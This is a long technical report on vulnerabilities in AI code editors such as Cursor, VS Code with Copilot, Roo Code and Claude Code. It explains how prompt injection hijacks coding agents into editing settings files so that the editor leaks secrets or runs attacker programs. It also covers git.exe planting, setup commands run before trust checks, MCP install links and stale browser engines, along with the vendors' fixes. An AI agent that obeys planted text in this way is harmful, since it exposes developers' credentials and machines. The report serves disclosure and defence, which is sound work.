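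Other vendors fixed different parts of the chain. Roo Code is an extension, so its developers don't control how VS Code treats JSON. Its search tool ignored a limit on reading files outside the workspace (CVE-2025-53097). According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53097* (2025), version 3.20.3 made the tool respect the limit, which reduces what a hijacked agent can steal. The flaw partly belongs to the older kind of attack because it involved a faulty tool, and the fix didn't change the editor's download feature.

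Junie has a CVE for the same kind of leak. Copilot and Kiro have no CVE for it, according to The Hacker News, and Anthropic addressed the problem in Claude Code with a security warning.

### A project setting that names a program

Some settings specify which program the editor runs, so that a team can, for example, keep its code checker in an unusual place. An attacker who hijacks an agent that can change such a setting can choose the program the editor runs, which is worse than leaking data.

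Marzouk used this approach against Cursor, Copilot, Roo Code, Zed and Claude Code, through settings files for VS Code and JetBrains editors. The Cursor flaw is CVE-2025-54130, which NVD's *CVE-2025-54130 Detail* (2025) lists as fixed in version 1.3.9. The flaws in Roo Code and Zed also have CVEs, while Anthropic again responded with a warning.

Microsoft's entry is harder to use because it gives no version number for checking whether a copy of VS Code is safe. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the catalogue record for CVE-2025-53773, lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a different program from VS Code, despite the similar name. The record also links to an account on another researcher's blog, Embrace The Red, so Marzouk was not the only person working on this kind of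 attack.

VS Code added a related protection a month later. Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released on 11 September, requires the agent to ask before editing common system folders, files outside the workspace and dotfiles, which have names starting with a dot and often hold configuration. Microsoft presents this as an additional layer of safety and does not connect it to a particular CVE. The same release added a "deservedly scary-looking warning", in Microsoft's words, to the option that approves all of the agent's actions in every project. Users had been turning the option on without enough thought, and some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically.

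The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed CVE-2025-53773 the day after its publication. It rated the technical impact as total but knew of no exploitation at the time and did not consider the attack easy to automate. But according to Resilient Cyber, Marzouk thinks attackers could exploit the vulnerabilities with fairly simple prompts and publicly known methods.

### A project file that covers several folders

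VS Code can open several folders as one project, such as a website and its server code. A separate project file lists the folders and can hold settings for all of them, so an agent that edits this file can change both the settings and which folders belong to the project. Approval rules often treat files inside a project more leniently than files outside it, so adding a folder could also weaken the rules for the files in it.

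MITRE's *Cursor is vulnerable to RCE via .code-workspace files using Prompt Injection* (2025) records the flaw in Cursor as CVE-2025-61590, a bypass of CVE-2025-54130. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker can run code on someone else's machine.) Cursor had protected one file that could hold dangerous settings, but the multi-folder project file could hold them too. The entry for the original flaw appeared on 4 August 2025 and the entry for the bypass on 3 October. Version 1.7 fixed the bypass.

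A vendor that protects files one by one can easily make this mistake, because it has to know every place the base editor reads settings from. Cursor inherited most of those places from VS Code, along with a feature that creates one of these project files without the user saving it.

Microsoft had the same problem in its own editor. CVE-2025-64660 affects VS Code before version 1.106.2, according to an entry dated 20 November 2025 in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Version 1.104 is affected, so the approvals Microsoft added in September did not close this route. Microsoft first classified the flaw as a way around a security feature, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) shows that the label changed to remote code execution five days after publication. The label matters because companies often use it to decide which updates to install first, and this flaw remained open until the customer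 acted, according to the Microsoft Security Response Center's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Roo Code also has a CVE for the multi-folder file.

Vendors also disagree about what these attacks require of the victim. Microsoft rated CVE-2025-53773 7.8 out of 10 for severity and classed it as a local attack that requires user action. The entry for Cursor's CVE-2025-61590 rates it 7.5 and classes it as a network attack that requires no user action. In both attacks, text from a stranger leads to code running on the developer's machine. The disagreement may be over whether asking the agent to do something counts as user action.

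### The vendors' responses, up to late 2026

| Editor feature | Cursor | Microsoft | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data file that triggers a download | CVE-2025-49150: downloads off by default since 0.51.0 | No CVE for Copilot; VS Code has a list of trusted domains | Roo Code: CVE-2025-53097, search tool restricted in 3.20.3. Junie: CVE-2025-58335. Kiro: no CVE. Claude Code: warning |
| Setting that names a program | CVE-2025-54130: fixed in 1.3.9 | CVE-2025-53773: fixed in Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12; approval for sensitive edits added in VS Code 1.104 | Roo Code: CVE-2025-53536. Zed: CVE-2025-55012. Claude Code: warning |
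| Multi-folder project file | CVE-2025-61590: fixed in 1.7 | CVE-2025-64660: fixed in VS Code 1.106.2 | Roo Code: CVE-2025-58372 |

The table lists ten of the 24 CVEs. Each CVE applies to a particular product, so the same weakness in three products can produce three CVEs. A product without a CVE may still have received a fix, since vendors sometimes change a feature without publishing one.

Cursor and VS Code now rely largely on asking the user before the agent changes a configuration file. For VS Code, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a default level that asks about actions the user hasn't already approved, and a level called Allow all that never asks. Agent sessions that run in a worktree, a separate copy of the project, always use Allow all. Microsoft's security guide for VS Code adds that even when sensitive edits require approval, a command or another tool may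 still change the same files.

Anthropic's warning leaves more of the work to the user. Anthropic says Claude Code can write only within the project, and calls this a clear security boundary. The boundary protects the rest of the disk from direct changes, but not the editor's project settings, which are inside the project. In a mode that accepts edits automatically, the user doesn't see each change before Claude Code makes it.

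A sandbox doesn't remove the problem if the agent and the editor share a project folder. Docker's *Workspace trust* explains that files an agent changes inside a Docker sandbox appear immediately on the developer's own machine. The editor, which runs outside the sandbox, can then act on them. Docker lists editor settings among the files at risk and advises developers to review an agent's changes as they would a contribution from a stranger.

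Programs other than the base editor also react to files. Cursor warns that if a developer has turned on automatic reloading, an agent's changes may run before anyone can review them. Web developers routinely use automatic reloading to see the effect of an edit immediately.

### Were the features safe before agents?

Marzouk argues that vendors of AI code editors effectively left the base editor out of their threat model, the list of attacks that a product's designers plan for. In his view, they assumed the editor's features were safe because those features had existed for years. The features were safe enough while a person wrote the files, but an agent that acts on its own turned them into ways to steal data or run code.

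This account of the history is only partly right. Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust in 2021 to guard against malicious projects, including those whose settings specify a program to run. The Cursor employee on the forum likewise said that an untrusted project can trigger a schema download and that prompt injection makes the risk worse. When a project opens, some editors also start programs from its files without involving a model.

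Cursor already required approval for some changes to configuration files before Marzouk's findings, although the rule had gaps.

Agents still change the danger considerably, in different ways for each feature. Before agents, someone who wrote a malicious project could make the editor contact a server, but had to choose the URL in advance. The request might reveal that a developer had opened the project, and their IP address, but it couldn't include a password from the developer's laptop because the attacker didn't know it. An agent can read the password first and then write a file with the password in the URL, which the editor sends to the server.

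When a setting names a program, the damage is the same as before, because a malicious project could already run code once the user had trusted it. But with an agent, the attacker no longer has to persuade the developer to trust a malicious project. The developer can open a project that honest colleagues wrote and trust it for good reasons, and the attacker only has to deceive the agent by putting text where it will read it, perhaps in a bug report.

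The multi-folder file gives the agent another advantage over a malicious project. The editor creates one of these files on the developer's machine during a session, so a downloaded project could not have included it, but the agent may be able to edit it.

Workspace Trust gives little protection against attacks through an agent, because an agent in VS Code runs only after the user has trusted the project. The editor will then use whatever settings the agent writes. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says VS Code bases trust decisions on workspaces, extensions, MCP servers and network domains. A file the agent writes belongs to a trusted workspace, even if text on a web page led the agent to write it.

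Security engineers call a program in the editor's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who should not have it. Extensions and ordinary programs could write the same files long before agents could, but an attacker who controlled one of them could usually run code already and had little need for the editor's help. The agent is unusual because it can write files and also takes instructions from text.

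Marzouk's claim therefore holds up better in a narrower form. The features were reasonably safe in a project the developer had good reason to trust, though never with files from strangers. Agents have weakened the assumption that the features are safe in trusted projects.

### "Secure for AI"

Marzouk proposes a remedy he calls "Secure for AI". It extends two principles that software companies already talk about, secure by design, meaning that security shaped the product from the start, and secure by default, meaning that the initial settings are the safe ones. Under his proposal, designers should also consider how someone could abuse a product's AI components over time. For an existing editor, this means reviewing old features whenever the company gives an agent a new way to trigger them.

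PromptPwnd, a group of vulnerabilities that the security firm Aikido disclosed at about the same time, is part of the case for applying the principle beyond editors. It affected projects that had connected an agent to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. Planted text could make the agent use privileged tools that the job gave it. Marzouk attributed both PromptPwnd and the editor vulnerabilities to connecting an agent to an existing application. According to Resilient Cyber, he expects similar gaps in cloud environments and collaboration tools.

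The "Secure for AI" principle lacks a clear test for whether a product has met it. Engineers could make it more concrete by listing every feature that contacts a server or starts a program because of a file's contents, and deciding whether each should still do so when an agent wrote the file. Extensions add their own features, so the list would differ between developers' machines. A company that maintains a fork would also have to repeat the work whenever it merges new code from VS Code, including for features its programmers have never used.

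## Projects and links that start programs when opened (Cursor, 2025–2026)

The attacks that Marzouk collected need a language model to follow a planted instruction, so a model that refuses will stop them. Other flaws in AI code editors work without the model, because the editor itself starts a program that a stranger supplied in a project's folder or through a link on a web page. Researchers found several of these flaws in Cursor in 2025 and 2026. Cursor fixed most of them but disputed that some were vulnerabilities.

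The simplest case involves Git, which most developers use to record changes to their projects. When Cursor opened a project on Windows, the places it searched for Git included the project's own folder. If the top level of that folder contained a file named `git.exe`, Cursor ran it, even if it was a different program. Mindgard reported the flaw to Cursor and published it seven months later, on 14 July 2026, in *Cursor 0day*.

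### How a search for Git can find the wrong program

An editor can use the copy of Git already on the computer, for example to show which lines the developer has changed. To run Git, the editor can give the operating system either the program's full path or only its name. If it gives only the name, the operating system searches a series of folders until it finds a program with that name.

Windows may look for a program in the editor's current working folder before it checks the usual places. That folder can be the project folder, and a stranger may have chosen everything in it. If an attacker puts a file with the right name there, Windows runs it instead of the real program.

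Security researchers call this attack binary planting. It exploits a weakness called an untrusted search path, which is number 426 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities.

Programmers have known about this mistake for years. In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core, which stores passwords for Git, ran a `git.exe` from the top folder of a downloaded project, according to The Hacker News (2026). Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) lists similar flaws in GitPython, Git LFS and two of Git's own graphical tools. The accepted fix is to run Git from a full, trusted path and not search the project folder for it.

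### What Mindgard tested

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, renamed the Windows Calculator `git.exe`, put it in a project and opened the project in Cursor. Calculator started without a prompt or warning, and more Calculator windows appeared while the project stayed open because Cursor kept running the file. A Windows process log showed Cursor launching the file with a routine request for the location of the project's root folder. An attacker's program would have run with the developer's full permissions.

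The log is strong evidence for the main claim, and HackerOne, the company that handles vulnerability reports for Cursor, reproduced the flaw. Some of Mindgard's other claims have less support. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News that Cursor had probably passed Windows the bare name "git", but said the firm hadn't verified this. The alternative is that Cursor's own code searched the project folder.

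Garraghan was more certain that VS Code does not do this and that Cursor introduced the behaviour after forking it. Mindgard's report includes no test of VS Code to support this. But Microsoft's documentation describes VS Code making the same request for the top folder, so Cursor may have inherited the request and changed only how it finds Git. If Garraghan is right, the flaw has a different origin from Marzouk's examples, in which vendors inherited risky features from the base editor.

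The last version Mindgard tested was 3.2.16, on 30 April 2026. In its report, Mindgard counts more than 197 new versions since December in one place and more than 70 in another, but says only that the flaw was present in "the latest tested version". By publication, Cursor had reached version 3.11 (newer than 3.2), which Mindgard had not checked.

Other companies made the same mistake. In June 2026, the security firm Cymulate reported that GitHub's Copilot CLI, a terminal agent, ran a project's `git.exe` at startup. Gemini CLI also did this when a developer started it from the project folder, as did OpenAI's Codex desktop app when it opened the folder. None of these products is a fork of VS Code, so the flaw doesn't depend on a shared base editor, and any new tool that calls Git on Windows can have the same flaw.

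### Seven months from report to publication

Mindgard emailed Cursor's security address on 15 December 2025, the day it found the flaw. (*Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* by Ofonagoro, 2026, gives 14 December, but Mindgard's own timeline is the better source.) Cursor promises to acknowledge such reports within five business days. A month later, after Mindgard had asked on LinkedIn for a contact, Cursor's head of security replied that the automated step that should have invited Mindgard to its private bug bounty programme had failed.

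Mindgard submitted the report again on 15 January, this time through HackerOne. The programme closed it the next day as out of scope and "informative", a label for reports without security impact. HackerOne reopened it after Mindgard objected, and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had received the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April, but Cursor did not answer. On 1 June, Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish.

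Cursor was handling other reports during these months. On 13 February, it published an advisory for CVE-2026-26268, another Git-related flaw, which the firm Novee had reported. So the delay shows only that Cursor's process failed for this report, not that it lacked a working process. Cursor later accepted responsibility for not replying to Mindgard promptly.

Publishing a flaw before the vendor has announced a fix informs attackers as well as users. Mindgard called such disclosure the "nuclear option" and argued that users needed to know because Cursor had stopped responding. A vaguer warning would probably not have hidden the exploit, since anyone who knows that Cursor runs a program from the project folder can guess how to exploit it.

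### When Cursor fixed it

The Hacker News reported on 15 July that there was still no patch. Its reporters had read all 33 of Cursor's published security advisories and found none about the flaw. But neither they nor Mindgard had test results for the current version, so the flaw might already have been gone.

Several later reports say that Cursor fixed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Forkast (2026) takes this date from another outlet, Tech Times. Ofonagoro, writing on 28 July, says only that Cursor quietly patched the flaw shortly before publication. A customer on Cursor's forum (*Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, 2026) quotes press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson said the company had "addressed" the flaw on 13 July.

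Cursor's statements from that week suggest that the flaw had not yet been fixed. *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (Rudra, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told the news site Dark Reading, "I can confirm we are addressing this". On 15 July, Cursor posted a public response on its forum, calling the report out of scope and recommending Workspace Trust. According to The Hacker News, Cursor did not name a fixed version in the post or say that the behaviour would change. If Cursor had shipped a fix two days earlier, it would have had good reason to mention it.

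Cursor confirmed a fix in an August update to its *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). The editor now finds Git itself, starts it from a full path that it has checked, and rejects any copy in the open folder or the folders above it. Cursor tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later. A Cursor employee confirmed in the same forum thread that the fix changed how the editor searches for Git and was separate from Workspace Trust. The customer had already tested a recent version and found that a planted `git.exe` no longer ran, even with Workspace Trust off.

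The flaw is therefore fixed in version 3.13.25, and possibly in earlier versions. Cursor has not stated in writing which version first included the fix or when it was released. It may have changed its code on 13 July and released the fix later, which would reconcile most of the reports, but no published evidence establishes the date. The written confirmation covers only the editor, not Cursor's command-line agent, in which Cymulate had reported the same weakness. Cursor closed that report after eight days.

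The missing details caused practical problems. The customer's security team had stopped the company's use of Cursor when the news broke and would not accept press articles as proof of a fix. VulnCheck's CVE entry, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), appeared on 17 July as CVE-2026-63093 and lists version 3.2.16 as affected. An advisory with the same title on VulnCheck's own site also lists all earlier versions. Neither gives a fixed version, so companies can't use them to tell which later versions are safe.

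### A setup command that ran before the trust question

For a time, Cursor's command-line agent could run a project's commands before asking whether the user trusted the project. Manifold Security reported this on 20 July 2026 and published its findings on 10 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*.

The flaw was in a feature that gives the agent a worktree, its own copy of the project, so that its changes don't disturb the developer's files. A new worktree lacks the components the project needs to run, so Cursor runs setup commands listed in a project file, usually to install those components. When a developer started the agent with the worktree option, Cursor passed the commands to the shell before asking about trust. Anyone who wrote the project could choose the commands. Manifold also found that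 the commands ran outside the agent sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on, and said that current builds still behaved this way.

A similar attack was possible a year earlier through CVE-2025-64109, in which a file in the same settings folder made the command-line agent start an attacker's MCP server as soon as the developer opened the project. Cursor treated that flaw as a vulnerability, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The worktree feature appeared five months after the fix and again ran a command from a project file without asking.

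Manifold argues that the two flaws differ only in which file holds the command. But the worktree flaw also required the developer to choose the worktree option, so it posed a smaller risk across all users, though it gave the attacker the same power over anyone who used the option. Cursor had fixed one file without preventing the next feature from repeating the mistake, much as it had protected one settings file in 2025 and left the multi-folder project file unprotected.

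Three days after Manifold's report, Cursor changed the order so that build 2026.07.23-e383d2b asks about trust before it runs the setup. Six days later, it closed the report as informative, on the grounds that the user has to clone or open an attacker's project and that Manifold had not demonstrated a way around Workspace Trust. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the fix, because the commands had previously run before the trust question.

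Some developers want the setup to run without asking for approval. In *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, a user reports as a bug that Cursor now asks before installing a project's components. Another user, in *New /worktree waits for approval due to sandbox*, calls Cursor "unusable" because creating a worktree needs approval. An employee replied that the team was working on a design that would remove those prompts. The complaint is fair, since someone who creates several worktrees a day has to approve the same commands repeatedly. Asking once per project, before the first setup, whether the user trusts it would avoid most of the repetition and still stop a stranger's commands.

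### MCP servers from project files and install links

When an MCP server runs on the developer's machine, the settings that add it to an editor include the command that starts it, so whoever writes those settings chooses a program for the editor to run. In CVE-2025-64109, the settings came with the project. A related flaw, CVE-2025-54136, let an attacker change an MCP server's settings after the user had approved them. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* lists that flaw as fixed in Cursor 1.3.

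Cursor also accepts links that contain all the settings for an MCP server, which saves developers from typing them. Clicking one opens Cursor, which displays a dialog asking whether to install the server. The developer doesn't have to open a project, so a prompt asking whether to trust a project offers no protection here.

SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025) describes CVE-2025-64106, a flaw that the security firm Cyata found in this dialog. A crafted link could make the dialog appear to install a well-known tool while Cursor ran a different command. The flaw also has a severity of 8.8. Cursor accepted it as its own and fixed it within two days of its discovery.

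Proofpoint, a security company, showed that install links remained dangerous after that fix. Its attack, CursorJack, relies on the developer approving a malicious server that looks routine. Infosecurity Magazine's *'CursorJack’ Attack Path Exposes Code Execution Risk in AI Development Environment* (2026) reports that in Proofpoint's tests, as of 19 January 2026, one click and one approval could run a command, depending on the computer's configuration. Proofpoint saw no case that worked without the user's approval.

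CursorJack is less clearly a flaw than the fault Cyata found, because Cursor asked the user first, and people can be persuaded to install malicious software on any computer. However, the dialog looked the same for links from trusted and unknown sources, so it gave developers little help in deciding. Proofpoint recommends that editors verify where an MCP server comes from and show more clearly what they are about to install. It also warns that developers who use AI tools may get used to accepting prompts without reading them, which would weaken the only check against the attack.

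### How many clicks each attack needs

The attacks on Cursor differ most in how much the developer has to do.

| Flaw or attack | What the developer does | Further clicks before the program starts | Cursor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git.exe` in the project folder (CVE-2026-63093) | Opens the folder on Windows | None | Fixed by version 3.13.25 |
| Project task that runs on opening | Opens the folder with Workspace Trust off | None | Default unchanged in September 2026 |
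| MCP server in a project file (CVE-2025-64109) | Opens the project in the command-line agent | None | Fixed in 2025 |
| Worktree setup command | Starts the command-line agent with the worktree option | None | Trust question now comes first |
| Misleading install dialog (CVE-2025-64106) | Clicks a link | One, to accept the dialog | Fixed within two days |
| CursorJack | Clicks a link | One, to accept the dialog | Notified by Proofpoint; no fix reported |

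Mindgard says the `git.exe` attack needs no user interaction, but according to the CVE entry it does. Both are describing a user opening the project. That counts as required interaction under the older of the entry's two scoring systems and as passive interaction under the newer one, meaning that the user does something ordinary without knowing its effect. "Passive" is the better description because a developer who opens a folder has no way to tell that it will start a program.

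### Whose decision is it to trust a project?

Cursor defends itself by citing what it calls shared responsibility, in which customers decide which projects, prompts, MCP servers and other inputs to bring into the editor, and Cursor provides controls for managing the risk. Its bug bounty programme generally excludes flaws that require a malicious input to be in the editor already. A spokesperson gave the same reason in The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*.

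Other vendors have reasoned similarly, including some that declined reports about their built-in browsers. OpenAI closed Cymulate's report about Codex, reasoning that an attacker who can replace `git.exe` already has access to the system. As The Hacker News points out, the attacker in Cymulate's report publishes a project with an extra file, which the developer downloads, and never touches the developer's copy of Git. GitHub and Google accepted Cymulate's reports as valid, but neither had released a fix by 4 June.

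The researchers reply that these products are meant for opening strangers' projects. Developers open such projects to review proposed changes, investigate bug reports and decide whether to use open-source software. Mindgard says developers expect to be able to open a project and inspect its files without running them. It adds that users can share responsibility only if the software shows them the decision they are supposed to make.

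Cursor's default settings support the researchers on this point. Workspace Trust is off in a new installation, so Cursor does not ask developers whether they trust a folder when they open it, and they have made no decision that Cursor could hold them to. The same default also lets a project start programs without exploiting a programming error. Oasis Security found in 2025 that a project could include a task set to run when its folder opened, and that Cursor would start it immediately (The Hacker News, 2025). Fixing the search for Git did not prevent this.

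Cursor also argues that the risk is small because the attack works only on Windows and needs a file with a specific name in a specific location. The Windows restriction does protect many developers, but the file requirement doesn't stop an attacker, who chooses the file's name and location.

Turning on Workspace Trust makes Cursor safer, but by an unknown amount. Cursor says that the restricted mode prevents malicious projects from running code automatically. Mindgard didn't test whether this stopped the old search for Git, and Cursor hasn't published a demonstration that it does. The protection also depends on the trust question appearing before any planted program runs. Copilot CLI ran the planted `git.exe` before its trust question appeared, and the worktree flaw had the same order, so answering "no" would have been too late in both cases.

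Mindgard also objects, less convincingly, that the vulnerable behaviour returned once a user trusted the project. A developer who trusts a project has already allowed it to start programs through its tasks and settings, so a planted `git.exe` would have given an attacker few new options. The same is true of someone who downloads a project to build it and run its tests. The flaw did the most harm to people who opened a project only to read its code.

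Cursor's restricted mode turns off the AI features, so users must choose between its protection and the agent. Zed waits until the user trusts a project before starting the project's own MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for the editor). It still starts the servers that the user has installed for all projects, because a malicious project cannot supply those. Zed's protection still depends on whether the user trusts the project, but the user gives up fewer features by delaying that decision.

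Even a developer who is asked whether to trust a project may be unable to judge well. Datadog Security Labs warns that an unfamiliar project may run code as soon as the user trusts it, before they type anything to the agent. The commands can be in many different files, including Git's own configuration, and an attacker needs the reviewer to miss only one. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws involving Git configuration in seven coding agents in September 2026, four of them still unpatched. A trust decision means little if the user cannot reasonably check what they are trusting, which weakens the vendors' argument for other agents as well as Cursor.

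Mindgard accepts that a company may decide which reports earn a reward, but considers customer safety a separate matter. Cursor's conduct fits that distinction, since it called the `git.exe` report out of scope and the worktree report informative, yet changed its code in response to both problems. It did not publish an advisory for the worktree fix, and its July changelog omitted the fixed build. Cursor has not notified developers who still run an older build of the command-line agent that they need to update.

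## An outdated browser engine inside the editor (Cursor and Windsurf, 2025)

An AI code editor contains most of a web browser, and it remains vulnerable to known browser flaws until its maker ships the fixes. In October 2025, the security firm OX Security crashed the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf by getting them to open a web page that exploited CVE-2025-7656, a flaw Google had fixed in Chrome three months earlier. Security researchers call such a flaw an n-day, a publicly known flaw that has been fixed at its source but is still present in a product that uses the code. The flaw was in third-party code, unlike Cursor's search for `git.exe`, which was a mistake in the editor itself.

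### How a browser fix reaches the editor

A fix for the browser engine passes through several organisations before it protects a developer, and it can wait at each of them.

Google adds a security fix to Chromium's public source code before releasing it in a new version of Chrome. In between, anyone can read the change and work out what was wrong. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) describes how Google shortened this wait by moving from a new version every four weeks to one every two weeks, starting with Chrome 153 on 8 September 2026. Mason and Ravichandran also expect more fixes to ship, because automated AI tools and outside bug reports are revealing more flaws.

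Electron then has to adopt the fix. Each major version of Electron uses one major version of Chromium. Electron 34 uses Chromium 132, for example, and Electron 37 uses Chromium 138. An application can get the fix by moving to a newer major version of Electron. Electron's developers also backport individual security fixes, which means copying them into older versions. A backport can leave the Chromium version number unchanged. According to Electron, version 34.5.7 added fixes for CVE-2025-4609 and CVE-2025-4664 but still contained Chromium 132.0.6834.210. Electron eventually stops maintaining each old version, and the application's maker then has to upgrade or backport the fixes itself.

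Microsoft chooses an Electron version for VS Code and tests the two together before release. In 2025 it released a new version about once a month. By mid-2026 it was releasing one every week (GitHub, 2026).

The maker of a fork then has to merge Microsoft's changes with its own and test everything again, which takes longer the more it has changed. A fork could take a new Electron version without waiting for the rest of VS Code, but in *Request*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, an employee explained that Cursor prefers not to because every new version can break something, and it would rather have the problems appear in VS Code first. Cursor once moved directly to Electron 42 and had to go back because of bugs in the upstream code. Waiting for VS Code is a sensible way to keep an editor stable, but it means that Cursor's users get a new browser engine after VS Code's users do.

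Finally, the developer has to install the update and restart the editor. Someone who leaves the editor open for two weeks keeps using the old engine throughout.

### OX Security's comparison and test

Before its October test, OX Security published a comparison of the two forks with VS Code. Cursor and Windsurf were both based on VS Code 1.99.3, four versions and about four months behind Microsoft's 1.103.2. Their Chromium was six major versions behind the latest, while Microsoft had kept VS Code's up to date. OX found at least 80 National Vulnerability Database entries that applied to the old Chromium version. Attackers had already exploited at least five of those flaws.

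OX cautioned that a browser flaw may not apply to a desktop application. Many Electron programs show only pages that their own developers wrote, so an attacker has trouble getting a hostile page into them. An AI code editor loses much of that protection because it has a browser for outside pages and an agent that can open one in response to a prompt.

OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* describes the October test, which started with a deep link, a link that opens an application, in this case Cursor. The link carried a prompt for the editor to visit a page in its Simple Browser. A script on the page then triggered the browser engine flaw and crashed the renderer. The harmful code was on the page, so a tool that scanned the prompt would have found only a request to open a web address.

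OX also tried the page in other editors. The page crashed the latest Cursor and Windsurf, as well as an old version of VS Code with a vulnerable Chromium, but not the current version of VS Code. This is good evidence that the old engine caused the crash, rather than some other change the forks had made.

The flaw was in V8, the part of Chromium that runs JavaScript. V8's Maglev compiler translates frequently used parts of a page's script into faster machine code while the page is running. Maglev stores numbers in fields of a fixed size, and when a calculation gives a number too large for its field, it stores a wrong one, an error called an integer overflow. A script could cause this by defining a function with an enormous number of inputs. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome on 15 July 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Security researchers report critical security flaws in Cursor and Windsurf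 IDEs*.

An overflow in a compiler can become a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program use memory in a way its programmers didn't intend. Much of a browser engine is written in C++, a language that leaves most of the checking to the programmer. OX's list for the old Chromium includes several common types:

- CVE-2025-5419 is an out-of-bounds flaw in V8. The program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for a piece of data.
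- In a type confusion, such as CVE-2025-6554, the program treats one kind of data as another.
- CVE-2025-2136 is a use-after-free. The program goes on using memory that it has already released for other purposes.

Often the process simply reads invalid data and crashes. If an attacker can control which data ends up in the wrong place, the process may run the attacker's instructions instead.

OX demonstrated the crash, but not its claims that an attacker could use the same flaw to run code, steal source code and credentials, and add malicious code to a developer's projects. Running code is plausible, since attackers had exploited two other V8 flaws on OX's list. However, turning a crash into code execution can take a great deal of work, and some flaws never allow it. OX's statement that it had "successfully weaponized" CVE-2025-7656 is therefore too strong for a test that only crashed a window.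 The thefts it describes would have required at least one more step.

### Between a corrupted renderer and the developer's files

If an attacker managed to run code in the renderer, the renderer's sandbox would still stop that code from opening the developer's files or starting a program directly, so the attacker would also need a way to escape the sandbox.

One such flaw was CVE-2025-4609, which OX Security's *The Aftermath of CVE-2025-4609* traces to the code that Chromium's processes use to send one another messages. On Windows, a process works with files and other processes through handles, which are references that the operating system issues. An attacker who controlled a renderer could make it claim to be a more trusted process, obtain handles belonging to the privileged browser process, and use them to run commands outside the sandbox. Google's fix makes Chromium reject that claim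 when it comes from an untrusted process.

According to OX, Google paid the person who reported the flaw $250,000, even though the exploit was only partial. The exploit required the attacker to already control the renderer. CVE-2025-7656 might have provided that control, so the two flaws could in principle have formed a complete attack on a Windows machine.

For that to work, both flaws had to be present in the same version of the editor. Cursor's users often paste their version details into bug reports, which makes it possible to check:

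- Cursor 1.1.3, from 15 June 2025, used Electron 34.5.1, according to *How does Cursor track with Visual Studio Code releases?*. That was too old to include the backported fix for CVE-2025-4609.
- Cursor 1.6.35, from 19 September, used Electron 34.5.8, as a user's report in *Minor Bug* shows. Electron had added the fix one release earlier.
- Cursor 1.7.39, from 8 October, also used Electron 34.5.8, according to *MacOS 26 (Tahoe) lag due to electron bug*.

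When OX contacted Cursor on 12 October, OX's page could still crash the editor, but Cursor had already fixed the sandbox escape that OX had written about in August. OX missed the fix because it judged both editors by their Chromium version number, which the backport hadn't changed. OX may have been right about Cursor in August, since the date of Cursor's update isn't known. OX gave no Electron version for Windsurf, so we can't check whether Windsurf had the fix too.

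Other sandbox escapes may have remained possible. OX's list of exploited flaws includes CVE-2025-6558, in Chromium's graphics code, and we cannot confirm from Cursor's version number that it had the fix for this flaw.

An attacker might also escape the sandbox without a second Chromium flaw, by sending requests that a more privileged process accepts. This is a greater concern in an editor than in an ordinary browser because Chrome gives web pages very little access to files, while an editor's own window must send requests to open and save them. The danger therefore depends on which renderer the attacker controls. An attacker who controls a renderer that draws only the outside page is still confined if the editor rejects that page's file requests. Control of the renderer that draws the editor's interface lets the attacker read the source code on the screen and send the same requests as the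 editor. Some built-in browsers have failed to keep outside pages separate from the editor's interface even without a memory-safety flaw.

### Why 94 CVEs are not 94 working attacks

In its report of 12 October 2025, OX counted at least 94 CVEs published since 21 March, when Cursor last updated its Chromium. That is an average of about one every 2.2 days over 205 days, though browser makers usually publish fixes in batches.

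Google had fixed the flaw OX tested 89 days before OX reported that Cursor and Windsurf still lacked the fix. Attackers had been able to study the fix for that long while the editors remained vulnerable. The 205-day figure is longer because it measures the age of the Chromium version.

OX's count is a poor estimate of how many attacks would have worked, partly because of backports. Cursor's Electron version already included fixes for at least four flaws that a count by Chromium number would include:

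| Flaw | What it allowed | Electron release with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-2783 | Escape from the renderer's sandbox on Windows | 34.4.1 |
| CVE-2025-4609 | Escape from the renderer's sandbox through messages between processes | 34.5.7 |
| CVE-2025-4664 | Leak of data from one website to another | 34.5.7 |
| CVE-2025-5419 | Reading or writing the wrong memory in V8 | 34.5.8 |

Electron announced the first fix in its notes for version 34.4.1. The last is documented in a change note by a software packager, teutat3s, in *electron-source.electron_34*, and Electron records the same backport for version 35.5.1. Three of the four fixes addressed flaws among the five that OX had singled out because attackers were using them. Cursor was therefore safer, by mid-September at the latest, than its Chromium version number suggested.

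Electron had apparently stopped backporting fixes to version 34, which Cursor was using. When Electron fixed a bug in autumn 2025 that slowed down Macs running macOS 26, it released the fix for versions 36 to 39 but not for 34. This would explain why Cursor had not received the fix for CVE-2025-7656.

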